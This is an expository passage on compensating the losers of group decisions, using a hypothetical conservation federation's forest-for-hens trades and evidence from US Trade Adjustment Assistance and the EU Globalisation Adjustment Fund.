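Some defenders of the test argue that people who lose from one decision will win from others, so everyone comes out ahead in the long run. Suppose the federation has a rate of 4, and the company buys a hectare for 5 thousand hens and later sells a similar one for 3 thousand. Chloe loses the equivalent of 11 thousand hens on the first deal and gains the equivalent of 13 thousand on the second. Together, the deals leave every member with 2 thousand more free hens and the same amount of forest. But if the company only ever wants to clear forest, Chloe loses every time. The argument is therefore good only for groups that trade in both directions.

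Others argue that a group should make its total gains as large as possible and deal with fairness separately, as governments do through taxes and benefits. Hammitt reports the economist Arnold Harberger's argument that changing the tax system is a cheaper way to help people than choosing projects based on who gains from them. Hammitt objects that the size of the total depends on the unit used to measure it, and that taxes can't make up for different losses among people with the same income. The second problem would be serious for the federation even if it could tax its members, because Chloe's income doesn't show how much she cares about forest.

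The strongest reason to compensate the losers is that it turns a disputed deal into one every member wants. If Chloe receives €35, nobody has to decide whether her loss is larger than Ana's gain. Without the payment, the test shows only that the winners' gains exceed the losers' losses in euros. The economist Karine Nyborg argues that total net willingness to pay is interesting but has no obvious moral significance, and that treating it as a measure of efficiency relies on assumptions of limited relevance to democratic decisions.

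However, compensating members for every loss would be impractical. Working out what each member is owed for a small deal could take more work than the deal is worth. Compensating every loss would also give members a claim whenever a vote went against them, although people who join a group usually expect to lose some votes. A reasonable compromise is to compensate members only for losses that are large or that keep falling on the same people.

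### Ways of paying

Money is the simplest compensation. If Ana pays €28 and Ben €7, Chloe gets €35 for a loss worth €30 to her, and all three come out ahead. But Chloe may feel insulted by an offer of money for a forest, and some members will refuse any compensation. If Chloe had inherited a fortune, she would need at least €300, which is more than Ana and Ben would pay.

The winners can also give the losers a larger share of what the deal brings in, if it can be divided. The villages could do this with the mining company's money. The federation can't do it with hens, so it would have to ask the company for something that matters more to Chloe. It could ask the company to spare part of the hectare as well as freeing the 5 thousand hens, but Chloe would need it to spare 0.69 of the hectare. The company would then be freeing 5 thousand hens for 0.31 hectares, or 16 thousand per hectare. It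 would be meeting Chloe's full exchange rate, and Ana and Ben would give up nothing.

The federation may do better to replace the lost forest elsewhere. Suppose the deal frees 5 thousand hens but loses a hectare of forest, and the federation's own staff can either restore a hectare or persuade farmers to free 2 thousand hens. If the delegate signs the deal and the staff switch one project from hens to forest, the federation ends up with 3 thousand more free hens and no less forest, a gain of 3 for every member.

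Members can also make concessions on other values. If Chloe cares about peat bogs and the others are nearly indifferent to them, Ana and Ben could agree to put bogs first in next year's campaign. This requires members to have different priorities. If everyone ranks the causes in the same order, the winners lose about as much from a concession as the losers gain.

Finally, the delegate can keep a record of each member's gains and losses and favour those who are behind. This can go wrong if the delegate does it by changing the exchange rate. Suppose the delegate sells a hectare for 5 thousand hens and then compensates Chloe by buying one for 6 thousand. Chloe loses 11 and then gains 10, and she, Ana and Ben all end up behind because the federation has the same amount of land and a thousand fewer hens. It is better to keep the rate fixed and compensate members with money or priority on other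 issues.

### Inflated losses and departures

Once a group pays for losses, members have a reason to overstate them. Suppose Chloe doesn't know what the deal is worth to Ana and Ben, and thinks the total is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100. If she claims a loss of *m* euros instead of her actual €30, she gains *m* − 30 when the total is at least *m*, which has a probability of (100 − *m*)/100. Her expected gain is highest when she claims €65. The true total is €50, so the deal fails, although it would have left €20 to share. Ben could also pretend to lose from the deal to be paid instead of paying.

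The pivot mechanism removes the reason to lie, but its charges go to someone outside the group instead of to the members who lose. A group could instead set standard payments in advance, such as €30 for each member who has registered an interest in forest. This would overpay some members and underpay others, but no member could raise the payment by exaggerating. Compensating members with more forest restoration instead of money also discourages false claims, because a member who doesn't care about forest would gain little from it.

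Members who aren't compensated for their losses can leave. If the company wants the federation to drop its objection to clearing a hectare, it is paying partly for Chloe not to object. If she leaves and objects on her own, the company may withdraw the offer, and Ana and Ben will lose gains worth €50. So they should be willing to pay her up to €50 to stay. But a member who loses nothing can also threaten to leave unless paid. Agreeing on the compensation rules when members join would make such threats less effective.

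### Trade agreements

Governments that sign trade agreements bargain for all their citizens, some of whom lose their jobs to imports. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance for these workers in 1962, as part of a deal to lower tariffs. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), the program was meant to ease the transition, compensate for harm and reduce political pressure for protectionism.

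The payments were unreliable from the start. Leibenluft reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years. In the 1970s unions called the programme "burial insurance". After Congress loosened the rules, officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, but the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years.

TAA was small compared with the losses. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The number of lost jobs also understates the harm. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, finds that most of displaced workers' losses come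 from lower pay in later jobs, which unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

Researchers disagree about how much TAA helped the workers it reached. A 2012 evaluation by the research company Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, partly because people earned less while they trained. The evaluation followed workers for only four years, during the Great Recession, and left out any benefit from making freer trade politically possible.

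Benjamin Hyman got a more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). Applications went more or less at random to investigators, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Hyman could therefore use records on 300,000 workers to compare similar workers who got different decisions by luck. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The lasting gains came from training, not the extended unemployment benefits. The method measures the effect on workers whose cases could have gone either way, so the benefit to clear-cut cases may differ. It is still better evidence than the earlier comparisons, in which participants may have differed from other unemployed workers in ways the researchers couldn't see.

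Compensation also seems to reduce opposition to trade. Leibenluft cites a study of the 2004 election in which job losses from foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more where officials had refused a larger share of workers' applications for compensation. In another study, counties with more approved applications filed fewer requests for tariffs, while rejected applications had no such effect.

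TAA has certified no new workers since 1 July 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) reports that by December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* (2025) notes that Congress had historically renewed and expanded the programmes alongside laws that cut tariffs. Help for workers who had lost from old agreements therefore depended on whether the government wanted new ones. In March 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 7805* (2026), to revive the programmes.

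The European Union started a similar fund in 2007. Claeys and Sapir estimate in *The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2018) that it helped just under 7,000 workers a year who had lost their jobs because of globalisation, or about 4 percent of all such workers. The estimate is rough because they had to assume that globalisation causes the same share of job losses in Europe as in the United States. The fund normally required at least 500 redundancies (originally 1,000), and the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had to approve each case. About a fifth of eligible workers had found a job before the money arrived. The Jacques Delors Institute found that by the end of 2017 the fund had used only 15 percent of its spending limit.

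By 2026 the fund had supported more than 185,000 people with €737 million, and since May 2026 it can also pay to train workers who are likely to lose their jobs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament approves €6.91m fund to help redundant workers in three nations*. The Brussels Times' *EU revamps worker aid fund to begin assistance before layoffs start* cites Commission figures showing that 81 percent of the workers it helped in 2023–2024 found a job within 18 months. This doesn't show that the fund made a difference, because there is no comparison with similar workers who got no help.

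### How compensation changes the rate

If the winners will actually pay the losers in money, the federation should use the rate based on willingness to pay, 4.12 thousand hens per hectare. Whenever the company offers more than that for a hectare, Ana and Ben can compensate Chloe in full and still gain. If the company sells a hectare for less than that, Chloe and Ben can compensate Ana.

Paying compensation usually costs something, such as the time spent checking claims. Suppose the winners have to spend *k* euros for each euro that reaches a loser. If the company offers *p* thousand hens for a hectare, where *p* is between 4 and 16, Ana and Ben together gain 20*p* − 50 euros and Chloe loses 43.64 − 2.73*p*. Nobody ends up worse off if

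*p* ≥ (50 + 43.64*k*) / (20 + 2.73*k*)

The same calculation for buying forest, when Ana is the loser, gives the highest price that the federation should pay for a hectare.

| Cost to the winners of each €1 a loser receives | Sell a hectare for at least (thousand hens) | Buy a hectare for at most (thousand hens) |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| €1.50 | 4.79 | 3.56 |
| €2 | 5.39 | 3.17 |
| €5 | 7.97 | 2.13 |
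| No compensation possible | 16 | 1 |

If compensation is free and reliable, a group can use a single rate without making any member worse off. As compensation gets more expensive, a no-deal band opens around that rate, and if the winners can't pay at all, it widens to the unanimous band from 1 to 16. The company's offer of 5 thousand hens is acceptable as long as each euro of compensation costs the winners no more than €1.67. A group willing to let some members lose can still use a narrower band or a single rate, but it needs weights it can defend to the losers.

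The delegate should count only compensation that is certain to arrive. Leibenluft, drawing lessons from TAA for workers who may lose their jobs to AI, argues that governments should commit enough money to match the losses, pay it quickly and not treat it as a bargaining chip. The federation could follow this advice by having Ana and Ben set aside the €35 before the delegate signs. The mandate could then allow the delegate to accept 5 thousand hens if the money has been set aside, and require a vote of the members if it hasn't.
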